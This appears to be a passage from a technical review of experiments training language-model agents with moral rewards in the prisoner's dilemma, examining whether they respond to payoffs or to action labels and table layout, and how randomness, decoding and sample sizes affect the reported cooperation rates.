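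For the deontological agents, this prompt is a fairer test than the name-only prompt, because copying the other player's last move never breaks their rule, whatever the labels mean. Copying is also the best play under the game-plus-deontological reward, and an agent that had learned to copy could do so with any pair of labels.

The written results don't clearly show that either type of agent was copying. An agent that copied would reciprocate both cooperation and defection more often than chance, but the results link the deontological agents to reciprocating cooperation and the game-plus-deontological agents to reciprocating defection. Even clear copying would not prove a moral motive, since models without game training can also favour a label that the history repeats, as Llama-3-8B did in Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's internal readouts.

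Tennant and colleagues report similar patterns for agents trained against another language model instead of tit-for-tat, so the results are less likely to depend on one training opponent. The comparison doesn't help separate values from labels, because both groups of agents learned with the same pair of labels.

### Prompts that would separate the possible causes

A better set of prompts would change one piece of information at a time. Every prompt would name the prisoner's dilemma, use the same description of the opponent and ask for the highest possible score in the same words. Researchers would then include or leave out three pieces of information, which makes eight prompts:

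- **Payoffs:** the points for each combination of cooperating and defecting, without the labels.
- **Key:** a sentence explaining which label means cooperating and which means defecting.
- **History:** both players' last moves, given as labels. Prompts without a history would state that this is the first round.

The history must not include the points from the last round. If a prompt shows that the agent chose action4, the opponent chose action3 and the agent got 4 points, the agent can work out that action4 means defecting, which the prompt was meant to leave out.

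The next table shows the best play in a single round for agents trained on each reward. It applies whether or not the prompt gives the payoffs, as long as the agent knows the usual ones.

| Prompt includes | Game | Deontological | Utilitarian | Game plus deontological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key and history | Defect | Cooperate after cooperation, either move after defection | Cooperate | Copy the last move |
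| Key only | Defect | Either move | Cooperate | Defect |
| History only | Guess | Copying is always allowed | Guess | Copy the last move |
| Neither | Guess | Either move | Guess | Guess |

Researchers could measure the effect of missing payoffs by comparing prompts with and without them, while including the key in both. If a selfish agent defects with the payoffs but chooses at random without them, it has failed to use the name of the game. If it defects equally often in both cases, its random choices with the original name-only prompt probably came from the missing key. Comparing prompts with and without the history would show whether the deontological and game-plus-deontological agents need a previous move to play as they did in training.

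Half of the prompts that include a key should reverse it, so that action3 means defecting. An agent that understands the key will switch labels to make the same move, while one that prefers a number will keep its label. The same reversal would work in the flat-cleaning story, where action3 would mean waiting and action4 would mean cleaning.

The flat-cleaning story also needs a complete ranking of its outcomes. One version could state that each flatmate most prefers to wait while the other cleans, then to clean together, then to leave the flat dirty, and least prefers to clean alone. Another could swap the last two, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into a game of chicken. If both versions also state that the other flatmate will wait this time, a selfish agent should wait in the prisoner's dilemma and clean in the game of chicken.

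If researchers sample 400 answers to a prompt, a cooperation rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. This covers only the uncertainty for one trained agent, so they would also need several training runs for each reward and should report each run separately. They should also give the untuned model the same prompts and compare its label probabilities with the trained agents'.

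### Transfer to ordinary situations

Tests like these would still resemble a game, and an agent might behave differently in ordinary situations. An and Du (2026) argue in *MoralReason* that the earlier tests were too similar to the training to show that the agents had learned general moral principles. They also object to the large number of training steps and to rewards based only on the final choice, which leave the agent's reasoning unknown. The prompt tests support the main objection, since the agents played most consistently on the prompts closest to their training and less consistently on the flat-cleaning story.

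An and Du trained Qwen-3-4B on written moral dilemmas instead of games. They took 680 dilemmas from an existing collection, choosing ones where people had disagreed about which of two actions was right. Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned through each dilemma from a utilitarian, a deontological and a virtue-ethics standpoint and chose an action for each. An and Du then trained Qwen-3-4B with GRPO, rewarding both its choice and its reasoning, and tested it on dilemmas it had not seen.

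The model's alignment score, which runs from 0 to 1, rose by 0.757 after utilitarian training and by 0.450 after deontological training. An and Du calculated the score by applying a softmax to the model's agreement with each of the three moral theories. A softmax at a low temperature magnifies small differences, so these gains don't measure increases in the share of correct choices. At a temperature of 0.1, for example, raising agreement with one theory from 0.5 to 0.7 while the other two stay at 0.5 would raise the score for that theory from 0.33 to 0.79.

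This test also has a weakness like the label problem in the game experiments. In the test dilemmas, the deontological choice was the first of the two actions 74.7 per cent of the time. If the prompts kept the actions in that order, a model that always chose the first action would agree with the deontological answer in about three quarters of cases. The utilitarian choice was the first action 58.5 per cent of the time. The new dilemmas also came from the same collection as the training dilemmas and had the same two-choice format, so they test new cases rather than a new kind of task.

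*Pedagogical Games*, a 2026 conference paper, provides more direct evidence of transfer from games. The researchers trained models on games with numerical payoffs and no moral language, then tested them in interactive environments with unrelated subject matter. Training on repeated public goods games reduced harmful actions by up to 35 per cent. This was the largest reduction they found, so the typical effect may be smaller. If the 35 per cent is a relative reduction, a model that previously took 20 harmful actions would take 13.

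Training on two-player reciprocity games, a type that includes the repeated prisoner's dilemma, produced no such transfer. The benefit also depended on matching the environment's complexity to the model's ability. *Pedagogical Games* therefore supports moral training on games in general, but not the idea that what a model learns from a two-player dilemma will transfer on its own.

One possible reason two-player training failed to transfer is that an agent can do well by copying a label or always choosing the same one, habits that are of little use in other tasks. In a public goods game, the agent must decide how much to give up for a group, which is closer to the choices it would face elsewhere. Researchers could test this explanation by training one group of models on a two-player game with different labels, wording and payoffs in every episode. If these models took fewer harmful actions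 in unrelated tasks, the narrow format of earlier two-player training would be a likely reason it didn't transfer. Tennant and colleagues also recommend more varied prompts and games for future training.

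## Whether trained agents respond to payoffs or to labels and positions

An agent trained on the game could have learned a value, such as a preference for high combined payoffs, and apply it to whatever payoffs the prompt contains. It could also have learned to choose a certain label, or whichever label is in a certain place in the payoff table, without using the numbers. Both kinds of agent play identically on the training prompt of Tennant and colleagues, which always called cooperating action1 and listed it first in the table. Payoff-free and name-only prompts can't separate them, because those prompts contain no numbers. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to keep the payoffs in the prompt and change the labels, the table or the game.

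Tennant and colleagues did all three. The table shows what each explanation predicts for four of their tests. The first three rows cover the selfish agent, which learned to defect, and the last covers the utilitarian agent, which learned to cooperate.

| Test | Agent applies a value to the payoffs | Agent picks a label | Agent picks a table position |
|---|---|---|---|
| New labels in the same order | Defects | Defects if it goes by the order of the numbers, otherwise no preference | Defects |
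| Old labels with swapped meanings | Defects | Cooperates | Defects |
| Rows and columns of the table both reversed | Defects | Defects | Cooperates |
| A game in which defecting gives the higher total | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |

### New labels and swapped labels

The agents played much the same with the new labels action3 and action4 as with the training labels. They had therefore learned more than a response to two exact strings of text. But the new labels kept the order of the old ones, so an agent that chooses actions by their order would also pass this test.

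The second test kept the training labels but swapped their meanings, so that action2 meant cooperating and action1 meant defecting. The selfish agent kept choosing action2, so it now looked very moral, while the agents trained with moral rewards looked worse than before. The agents were following the labels. Payoffs can't explain these results, and neither can position in the table, because the printed prompt still listed the cooperative move first.

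Tennant and colleagues conclude that the model had learned the "semantics" of the two labels and could not reason about them in reverse. This may overstate what the model understood, because an agent that gives action2 out of habit, without having learned what it stands for, would produce the same result.

The swap is a weaker test for the deontological agent because that agent came close to copying its opponent's last move in the tests with new labels, and copying never breaks its rule, whatever the labels mean. Suppose it had chosen action1 after the opponent's action2 in 20 per cent of cases. After the swap, it would defect against a cooperator 20 per cent of the time, compared with almost never before. The utilitarian agent, which chose the cooperative label after either move, would go from never breaking the rule to breaking it whenever its opponent had cooperated. The size of the change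 therefore matters, but the written results do not give it.

The selfish agents that trained with reversed labels from the start also learned to defect. This fits both explanations, because training can teach an agent to choose either label as easily as it can teach the agent to value its own payoff.

### Reordering the payoff table

Tennant and colleagues also reordered the rows and columns of the payoff table, keeping action3 as the label for cooperating. The next table shows which label the selfish agent favoured under each order.

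| Order | Column headings | Row headings | Favoured label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | action3, action4 | action3, action4 | action4 (defect) |
| Columns reversed | action4, action3 | action3, action4 | action4 (defect) |
| Rows reversed | action3, action4 | action4, action3 | action4 (defect) |
| Both reversed | action4, action3 | action4, action3 | action3 (cooperate) |

Reversing only the rows or only the columns made little difference to most agents. Reversing both made the selfish agent choose the cooperative label as often as it had chosen the other label before, so it appeared more cooperative than the utilitarian and deontological agents. The utilitarian agent had cooperated almost every time with the original table, so it probably cooperated less with the fully reversed table.

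An agent that reads payoffs would not change its move, because all four tables describe the same game, and neither would an agent that always chooses the higher number. Tennant and colleagues point out that the cooperative label had moved to the bottom left of the table, where the label for defecting used to be, and suggest that the agents had attached meaning to the relative order of the labels. The bottom-left position can't be the whole explanation, because reversing only the rows also puts the cooperative label there, and the agents hardly reacted to that.

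All four results would fit a majority rule, in which the agent picks the label that most clues in the prompt place second. The three clues are the numbers, the column headings and the row headings. If one set of headings is reversed, two of the clues still point to action4, and if both are reversed, two point to action3. This rule is only a guess at what the agents did, and it fails for the swapped training labels, where both sets of headings put action1 second but the selfish agent chose action2. An agent may give a familiar label more weight than its position, but it has only the order to go by when the labels are unfamiliar.

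Either way, the payoffs did not determine the selfish agent's move in both tests. The reversed table also shows that a test with only one layout can mislead, since the same agent would appear selfish with one table and cooperative with another.

### Four other games

Another test for a learned value keeps the layout and changes the payoffs. Tennant and colleagues gave the agents four more games in the format of the training prompt, with the labels action3 and action4. Each cell below lists the agent's payoff first.

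| Game | Both cooperate | Only the agent cooperates | Only the agent defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 4, 4 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Chicken | 2, 2 | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 3, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |
| Defective coordination | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 4, 4 |

In the last two games, "cooperating" is just a name for the first row. In Bach or Stravinsky, two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. In defective coordination, both players do best if they both choose the move called "defecting".

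The researchers scored the agents by moral regret, which is the highest moral reward an agent could have obtained in a game minus the moral reward it did obtain. Each agent played 50 rounds of each game against an opponent that moved at random, and the researchers averaged the results over five training runs.

Deontological regret was very low for the deontological agents in all the games. This doesn't show that they used the payoffs, because the rule depends only on the opponent's last move. The result for defective coordination is evidence against it. The researchers scored action3 as cooperation in that game, but an agent that used the payoffs to help the other player would usually choose action4. To follow the rule as scored, an agent had to identify cooperation by the action's number or its position in the table.

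**Utilitarian regret** can show whether an agent uses the payoffs, but only in a game where the best move changes. The next table gives the expected result of each move against a random opponent. In stag hunt, for example, cooperating produces a total of 8 or 3 points with equal probability, for an average of 5.5. The last two columns give regret as a percentage of the highest total in the game's payoff table.

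| Game | Total if the agent cooperates | Total if it defects | Regret if it always cooperates (%) | Lowest expected regret (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 3 | 17 | 17 |
| Stag hunt | 5.5 | 2.5 | 31 | 31 |
| Chicken | 4.5 | 2.5 | 10 | 10 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 2.5 | 2.5 | 50 | 50 |
| Defective coordination | 1 | 4 | 88 | 50 |

Cooperating is the better move in stag hunt and chicken, and it makes no difference in Bach or Stravinsky, so an agent that always cooperates does as well in those games as one that calculates the totals. Only the defective coordination game distinguishes the two, and the utilitarian agent kept cooperating in it. Its choices suggest that it cooperated, or picked action3, out of habit without checking the payoffs. Tennant and colleagues suggest that this bias came from training on the prisoner's dilemma, where the agent had no reason to add up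 the payoffs.

The pattern of regret is also consistent with a habit of cooperating. Tennant and colleagues report that the agents had less utilitarian regret in chicken than in the prisoner's dilemma and more in the other three games, and that the utilitarian agent did especially badly in defective coordination. An agent that always cooperates would produce the same ranking. But much of the ranking comes from the games themselves. In Bach or Stravinsky, even the best possible play leaves half the points unclaimed, so high regret in that game doesn't show that an agent failed to transfer its values.

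The selfish agent faces a similar test in Bach or Stravinsky. Against a random opponent, it would earn an average of 1.5 points a round from the first move, called cooperating, and 1 from the second, so it should prefer the first. In the prisoner's dilemma, it should prefer the second. The researchers describe each agent's choices as generally similar across the five games, which suggests that the selfish agent did not switch. This evidence is weaker, because the agent didn't know that its opponent moved at random, and the best move in this game depends on what the opponent does.

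The printed prompts also contain a possible flaw. All four state that the agent got 4 points and its opponent none when the agent last played action4 against action3. That is correct for the prisoner's dilemma but contradicts the tables of the other games. In defective coordination, for example, both players would have got nothing. The mistake is harmless if it is only in the printed examples, but if the agents saw it, they had conflicting information about the payoffs, and the prompt would have caused some of their failure to adapt.

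### What the agents may still have learned from the payoffs

The tests don't rule out a mixture of the two explanations. The most frequent choice of an agent that uses the labels a lot and the payoffs a little would still follow the labels. To detect a mixture, researchers could hold the labels and layout fixed, vary one payoff in small steps and measure the probability that the agent chooses each label. A selfish agent that uses the payoffs should become less likely to defect as the payoff for mutual cooperation rises above the 4 points for defecting alone.

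Several results fit either explanation, including the play with new labels, the small effect of reversing only the rows or only the columns, and the utilitarian agent's cooperation in stag hunt and chicken. The two explanations predict different results for the swapped labels, the fully reversed table and defective coordination, and all three are evidence against the agent simply applying its value to the payoffs.

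These findings come from one small model that had to answer without reasoning. A larger model that wrote out the payoffs before choosing might do better on the same tests.

### Labels and answer formats in other training experiments

Garcia Segura and colleagues, who trained the same model to steer an opponent's learning, repeated their prisoner's dilemma experiment with the actions in reverse order. They trained new agents for this prompt. The steering agent averaged 3.99 points a round and its opponent 0.02, almost the same as before. Training therefore works with either order, but the experiment did not test how an already trained agent would respond if the order changed.

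In their experiments, the untrained model cooperated about 75, 50 or 25 per cent of the time in the same game, depending on which pair of labels they chose.

In chicken, where each player does best by doing the opposite of the other, the labels could affect who won. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained two ordinary learners, one of which also saw a count of earlier outcomes. The player with the count came out ahead in 80 per cent of runs when both players used the labels S and G, but its opponent came out ahead in every run when the opponent used N and M instead. The new labels changed how often the opponent swerved at the start, and training then strengthened that early pattern. A label can therefore influence what an agent learns even if the trained agent responds to payoffs.

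Piche and colleagues observed that their models' behaviour can depend on the answer format the prompt requests. They followed a published recommendation to choose one format that works well enough and keep it. Using one format is reasonable for comparing training methods, but the reciprocity they obtained with Advantage Alignment might not hold under a different one.

Swapping the labels would help show whether those agents, which learned to open by cooperating (answering A) and then reciprocate, respond to payoffs or to labels. An agent might have learned only to open with A and then copy the other player's last label. With the meanings swapped, it would defect on the first move but still reciprocate after that against most opponents. But two copies of it would both open with A and then copy each other, so they would defect for the whole game and each earn 1 point a round instead of 3.

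### Random labels and payoffs during training

When an agent trains on a single payoff table, it may earn as much by repeating one move as by using the payoffs to choose. Varying the table can remedy this. Suppose an agent with the utilitarian reward faces a random opponent and plays the prisoner's dilemma in half of its rounds and defective coordination in the other half. Always cooperating earns an average of 3 points a round, always defecting earns 3.5, and choosing the better move in each game earns 4.5. Using the payoffs therefore earns at least 1 point a round more than repeating one move, an advantage that does not exist when the agent trains on the prisoner's dilemma alone.

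*GIFT* (2026), which trains language models on a collection of games, varies its payoff tables in a similar way. During training, it randomly multiplies a table by −1 or leaves it unchanged, and shifts every entry up or down by 100. It also presents the games through several prompt templates. The shift doesn't change any best response, but multiplying by −1 can. In the prisoner's dilemma, it turns the payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1 into −3, 0, −4 and −1, so the move called cooperating now earns more whatever the opponent does. An agent that always chose the same label or position would then be wrong about half the time.

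There is evidence that models trained on varied payoffs depend less on layout. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on a new random payoff table at every step. The games were zero-sum (one player's gain is the other's loss) and had two or three moves per player. One version learned from worked answers, and the other received a higher reward the less either player could gain by changing strategy.

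On new games with five moves per player, the untrained model came close to an equilibrium in 2 per cent of games. This rose to 61 per cent after training on worked answers and 37 per cent after training with the reward, although the three reward runs ranged from 14 to 58 per cent. These figures count the best of four answers. With a single answer, the rates after training were 33 and 21 per cent respectively.

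Nie and colleagues then shuffled the rows and columns, a test similar to the one that changed the selfish agent's choices. The trained model's average score moved by only 0.02 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Rescaling and shifting the payoffs had similarly small effects. The comparison is limited because this model was larger and listed probabilities instead of naming a label. Players also cannot cooperate in a zero-sum game, so the result shows that a model can learn to use payoffs, but not that it can learn a moral value from them.

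The closest evidence for the prisoner's dilemma comes from Caiata, Pulyassary and colleagues (2026), in *Strategy, Not Payoffs*. They trained 49 models of at most 3 billion parameters on 15 games, using a separate copy of each model for each game. Every example had new payoffs, random capital letters as labels and a random order of actions. The models learned to give the equilibrium move, which is to defect in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.

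Training on the prisoner's dilemma also improved the models' play in two other games, Deadlock and Compromise. In both, defecting earns a player more whatever the opponent does, and mutual defection is better for both players than mutual cooperation. The letters and positions were random, so the improvement could not have come from a habit of choosing a particular letter or position. Models about the size of Gemma2-2b-it can therefore learn to find the right move from the payoffs.

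However, the models learned something narrower than self-interest. Their training did not carry over to the harmony game, where cooperating always earns a player more than defecting. Caiata and colleagues attribute this to a contrast between self-interested and cooperative play, but a self-interested player should cooperate in that game too. The models may have learned a shortcut that works only in the first three games, such as choosing the move that earns a player more than their opponent when the two choose differently. A model that followed this shortcut strictly would have got worse at the harmony game, so the shortcut is at best part of the explanation.

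When the payoffs vary but the right answer doesn't, an agent can learn such shortcuts. In the prisoner's dilemma examples, the right answer was always to defect, whatever the payoffs. The selfish agent that Lu and colleagues trained may have taken a similar shortcut, since it always cooperated first even though the correct first move varied in its examples.

Randomising labels and payoffs seems to help, but nobody has measured by how much. Neither Caiata and colleagues nor Nie and colleagues trained comparison models on fixed labels or a single payoff table. A direct test would give two groups of agents the same moral reward, randomise the labels and payoffs for only one group, and have both play defective coordination.

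The test prompts would need random labels too, like those in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, where the letter that means cooperating can change from one round to the next. An agent that always picks the same letter would then cooperate about half the time, as would an agent that chooses at random. Researchers would therefore have to report how often an agent chose each letter as well as how often it cooperated.

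## How random the choices are

An agent can cooperate half the time without choosing at random, for example by alternating between the two moves. An average over several agents can also be 50 per cent if half of them always cooperate and the rest always defect. To interpret such a rate, we need the individual choices and the prompts that produced them.

### Five explanations for a rate near 50 per cent

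The table gives ten example moves for each explanation, with C for cooperating and D for defecting.

| Explanation | Example moves | How to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is unsure in every round | C C D C D D D C D C | The cooperative label has a probability near 50 per cent in every prompt, and one move doesn't help to predict the next |
| The agent mixes on purpose | D C C D D C D C C D | The same, but the rate moves to 70 per cent when the task calls for 70 per cent |
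| The agent alternates | C D C D C D C D C D | The move changes in almost every round, compared with about half of rounds for random choices |
| The training runs disagree | One run: C C C C C C C C C C; another: D D D D D D D D D D | Each run has a rate near 0 or 100 per cent |
| The agent picks the label listed first | C D D C C D C C D D | The cooperative label came first in rounds 1, 4, 5, 7 and 8, and the agent cooperated only in those rounds |

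The same moves can come from an agent that is unsure, one that randomizes on purpose, or one that follows the order in which the prompt lists the options. To distinguish uncertainty from deliberate randomizing, researchers have to change the task so that it calls for a different rate of cooperation. They can detect an effect of listing order only if they recorded the order in each prompt.

Ten moves are also too few to establish a rate. Ten tosses of a fair coin give exactly five heads only about a quarter of the time. Perfect alternation is stronger evidence of a pattern, since a fair coin would produce it, on average, once in 512 runs of ten tosses.

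### Even splits in matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One player wins a point from the other if the choices match and loses a point if they differ. In equilibrium, both players choose at random with equal odds, because an opponent can exploit any pattern. The prisoner's dilemma doesn't require randomness, so matching pennies is a better test of whether an agent that splits its choices evenly is also unpredictable.

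Lekeas and Stamatopoulos had models play 50 rounds of this game against copies of themselves, with a prompt that stated the 50/50 equilibrium. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B chose each side exactly half the time, but both copies alternated in step, so the player whose goal was to match won all 50 rounds. The other player, whose goal was to mismatch, never broke the pattern even though it had access to the full history. Qwen2.5-32B did nearly the same, with a final score of 42 to −42.

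Different large models still alternated much of the time when they played each other with sampling at a temperature of 0.7, and one player led by as much as 64 points. Each round changes the lead by 2 points, so that player must have won about 41 of the 50 rounds.

Those models date from 2024, but newer ones also produce even splits without choosing at random. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested six recent models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on single decisions in a similar game. Half of the prompts listed one action first and half listed the other. When both ways of matching gave the same payoff, each model, after reasoning, chose the first-listed action in at least 96 per cent of its replies. The models therefore chose each action about half the time overall, even though the order of the options almost completely determined the choice.

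Foster then made one way of matching pay four times as much. In equilibrium, the player who receives this prize should still choose each action half the time, because that player's best mix of actions depends on the opponent's payoffs. The models instead chose the action with the larger prize in 95 to 99.7 per cent of replies. In an earlier experiment, people did so 96 per cent of the time.

### The even split of the game-plus-deontological agents

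The agents that Tennant and colleagues trained on the game-plus-deontological reward learned to cooperate or defect "with equal probability across the five runs". They also learned to avoid defecting against a cooperator. This second result rules out three of the five explanations. An agent would defect half the time after its opponent cooperated if it was unsure in every round, mixed evenly on purpose, or followed the listing order. The listing order would produce this even split because the researchers shuffled the labels in the prompt text.

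The runs could still have differed from one another, because an agent that always defects against tit-for-tat rarely gets the chance to break the rule. If two of the five runs always defected and three always cooperated, the average cooperation rate would be 60 per cent, which is close to one half on a chart.

The agent may also be alternating, which can look like reciprocity against tit-for-tat. Suppose the agent plays C D C D. Tit-for-tat copies each move one round later, so it plays C in round 2 and D in round 3. The agent therefore cooperates in round 3 after its opponent cooperated, and defects in round 4 after its opponent defected. From round 3 on, its moves match those of an agent that copies its opponent.

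Playing against a random opponent can distinguish an agent that copies its opponent's last move from one that alternates between cooperating and defecting. The copying agent would match the opponent's last move every time, while the alternating agent would match it about half the time. Neither behaviour involves chance, so an equal number of cooperative and defecting moves is not evidence that these agents chose at random.

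### Play that became "closer to random" without payoffs

Tennant and colleagues describe their agents' choices as closer to random on the flat-cleaning and name-only prompts. The name-only prompt contains no history, so only the order of the labels changed from one test round to the next. An agent that always chose the first label would have appeared to choose completely at random.

The published description of the tests doesn't state the decoding setting, which affects how the cooperation rates should be interpreted. With greedy decoding, an agent always gives the same answer to the same prompt. If the name-only prompt also listed the labels in the same order both times it mentioned them, it had only two versions, and each agent's cooperation rate could only have been close to 0, 50 or 100 per cent. A rate near 50 would then mean that the agent's choice depended on the order of the labels.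 With sampling, the same rate could reflect real uncertainty between the two choices.

The flat-cleaning prompt also gives both players' last moves, so it has at least four times as many versions. Across these versions, an agent could choose each option half the time by copying the friend's last choice, by repeating or reversing its own, or by following the order of the labels. Measuring its choices separately for each history and each label order would show which rule it was using.

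### How large the error bars should be

For each reward, the five trained agents each made 50 test decisions against a random opponent. About 125 of these 250 decisions came after the opponent cooperated, and about 125 after it defected. If each group's 125 decisions are independent and the true rate is 50 per cent, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 125), or about 4.5 percentage points. The 95 per cent margin is 1.96 times that, or about 9 points either way.

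However, decisions from the same agent are not independent evidence about the training method, because they come from the same weights. To estimate how agents trained this way generally behave, we should count each training run as one observation. Suppose the five runs' cooperation rates have a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error is 20/√5, or 8.9 points. With only five observations, the multiplier for a 95 per cent confidence interval rises from 1.96 to 2.78, so the margin of error is about 25 points. A reported rate of 50 per cent would be compatible with anything from 25 to 75 per cent.

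Longer tests would reduce the margin only a little. Each run contributes about 25 decisions per state, so even identical agents choosing by coin toss would differ with a standard deviation of 10 points. Removing this noise from the 20-point standard deviation leaves about 17 points of real variation between agents, so the margin would still be about 21 points with unlimited test rounds. Training 20 agents instead of five would reduce the margin to about 9 points.

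Differences this large are plausible because some Advantage Alignment runs became unstable while others with the same reward did not. Tennant and colleagues based the 95 per cent intervals in their regret chart on 50 test games and five runs, but they don't state in the caption whether the unit of analysis was the game or the run.

Ye and colleagues treated each run as one observation in their tests of prompt formats, with 30 runs per condition. Even so, the interval for GPT-5.2's 75.2-point drop in cooperation was wide, from 62.0 to 88.3 points. Their runs were repeated games with one released model, so this interval doesn't include the variation between training runs.

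### Greedy and sampled play

Greedy decoding turns a small preference into a fixed choice. If an agent gives the cooperative label a probability of 60 per cent and the other label 40 per cent, sampling at temperature 1 produces cooperation 60 per cent of the time. The rate rises to 64 per cent at a temperature of 0.7, 88 per cent at 0.2, 98 per cent at 0.1 and 100 per cent under greedy decoding.

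Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested Llama-3-8B on 100 prompts with invented histories. The model gave Defect an average probability of about 61 per cent, and Defect was the more probable answer on every prompt. With greedy decoding, the model would therefore have defected every time, but with sampling at temperature 1 it would have cooperated about two times in five.

In a repeated game, each recorded move becomes part of the next prompt, so a small preference in the first round can affect the rest of the game. When the prompt didn't name the game, Llama-3-8B cooperated in 51 per cent of sampled rounds and in every round under greedy decoding. Repeating a greedy game gives the same moves, so the lack of variation doesn't mean the model was confident.

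Greedy decoding also makes a player easy to exploit when it needs to be unpredictable. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos included 12 random games in which the only equilibrium requires players to randomize their moves. In five of them, copies of Llama-3-8B using greedy decoding repeated the same pair of moves from the second round on, and one player lost every remaining round.

The decoding setting can change which strategy a trained agent appears to have learned. For example, an agent might always cooperate after the other player cooperates, and cooperate 60 per cent of the time after the other player defects. It would sometimes retaliate under sampling, but would look like an unconditional cooperator under greedy decoding.

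### Can models draw at random when asked?

Some strategies need random choices with a specific probability. Generous tit-for-tat, for example, might forgive 10 per cent of defections. Recent experiments suggest that a language model instructed to do this would often fail.

Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked eight models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise. When the probability was 49 per cent, the models answered "0" almost every time, and just above 50 per cent they switched to "1". Raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's temperature to its maximum made almost no difference. A player that behaved this way would never forgive if told to forgive one defection in ten. Two such players could get stuck taking turns defecting, which is the problem that occasional forgiveness is supposed to solve.

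Models can often state the correct probabilities even when their choices don't follow them. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to choose A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent. It chose A in all 200 calls, but when asked to describe the distribution in a single reply, it gave 70 and 30 per cent.

The highest available temperature, 2, was too low to produce a 70/30 split on some tasks, where the scores of the two most likely answers differed by more than 14. A gap of 14 would require a temperature of about 17. At a temperature of 2, the less likely answer would appear about once in 1,100 draws.

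A model can also match one target by accident. In the same study, the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B came within 2 percentage points of the 70/30 target, but it missed an even split by 41 points, choosing one side about 91 per cent of the time. Researchers therefore need to test several probabilities before concluding that an agent can randomise its choices as instructed.

Giving the model its earlier choices can create new patterns. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to draw random digits. When the prompt contained only its last draw, the model tended to alternate between low digits and 7. When it saw the whole history, its draws were closer to uniform, but it still avoided digits near the last one. Tennant and colleagues' training prompt also contains only the last round, so an agent that tried to randomize between cooperating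 and defecting might end up alternating between them.

Models asked for several random answers at once tend to include a set number of each. When Yang and Zhang asked for ten answers in one reply, each with a 15 per cent chance of being "1", most models usually gave exactly one "1". Independent draws would do so only 35 per cent of the time. An agent that planned ten rounds this way could have the right average but still be predictable, because an opponent that had seen the one rare move would know that no more were coming in those rounds.

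Models are much better at making random choices when they have an outside source of randomness. Gu and colleagues put a random number between 0 and 1 in the prompt, and Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters converted it into evenly distributed digits, while those with 1.7 billion or fewer did not. The successful models worked out the conversion step by step. Gemma2-2b-it, the model that Tennant and colleagues trained, has fewer than 4 billion parameters and had to answer without reasoning, so it might not be able to do the conversion.

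Foster found that a random-number tool also helped the newer models follow stated probabilities. But most of them remained exploitable in the game, where they had to choose the probabilities themselves. A trained player that needs to randomize its moves must therefore learn both to choose good probabilities and to follow them, and a random-number tool helps only with following them.

### How reinforcement learning narrows the choices

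Researchers measure how random a model's choices are by the entropy of its output probabilities. With two moves, entropy is 1 bit when the probabilities are 50/50, 0.47 bits at 90/10 and 0.08 bits at 99/1. Reinforcement learning usually lowers entropy. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes this as a feedback loop in which training makes successful answers more probable, the model then tries fewer alternatives, and the next updates reinforce an even narrower set of answers.

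In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026), the entropy of the first token fell steadily during training and the outputs became more alike. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that entropy dropped sharply early in training unless the researchers intervened. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) attributes the decline in entropy mainly to updates that reinforce better-than-expected answers, and shows that reweighting those updates reduces it.

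Models lose variety in other stages of training too. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compared 15 base models with their instruction-tuned versions on choosing random numbers, and every one became less uniform after tuning. Jang and colleagues followed the open model OLMo-2 through its training and measured the average share of answers that would have to change to match a requested distribution:

| Training completed | Average error (%) |
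|---|---|
| Initial training on text | 23.6 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 32.1 |
| Training on preferences between answers | 41.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | 44.2 |

Reinforcement learning reduced the model's variety the least, but the model had already lost much of it by then. The order of the stages was fixed, so the comparison can't show what reinforcement learning would have done by itself.

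These studies did not train models on the prisoner's dilemma, but we can work out the direction of the effect there. Let p be the probability of cooperating in some state, and suppose the model can only choose one of the two legal moves. In basic reinforcement learning, the average update to the difference between the moves' scores is proportional to p × (1 − p) × (reward for cooperating − reward for defecting). The update shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1 but keeps its direction. If cooperating always brings a higher reward in that state, training therefore keeps pushing p towards 1 instead of letting it settle at 60 or 70 per cent.

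A KL penalty limits this movement, but often only slightly. With a penalty of weight β, the best policy multiplies the original odds by e raised to the power of (reward difference / β). If the difference is 1 point and β is 0.2, even odds become about 148 to 1, or a probability of 99.3 per cent. Tennant and colleagues tried starting values of 0.1 and 0.2 for β, but they also rescaled the rewards, so this figure doesn't apply directly to their agents.

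A fully trained agent should therefore cooperate close to 0 or 100 per cent of the time in any state where its reward clearly favours one move. The utilitarian agents' near-constant cooperation fits this. After an opponent's defection, however, the deontological reward is the same for both moves, so chance updates could push different training runs towards different moves. Researchers can add an entropy bonus to keep an agent's choices varied, but that alone wouldn't teach it to forgive exactly 10 per cent of defections.

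### What a study should report

For each run, a study should give the agent's probability of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. If the agent answers without reasoning, researchers can calculate this from the probabilities the model assigns to the action labels. If it reasons first, they need to estimate it by sampling many complete answers. They should also break the results down by label order and publish some full sequences of moves, since alternation doesn't show up in an average.

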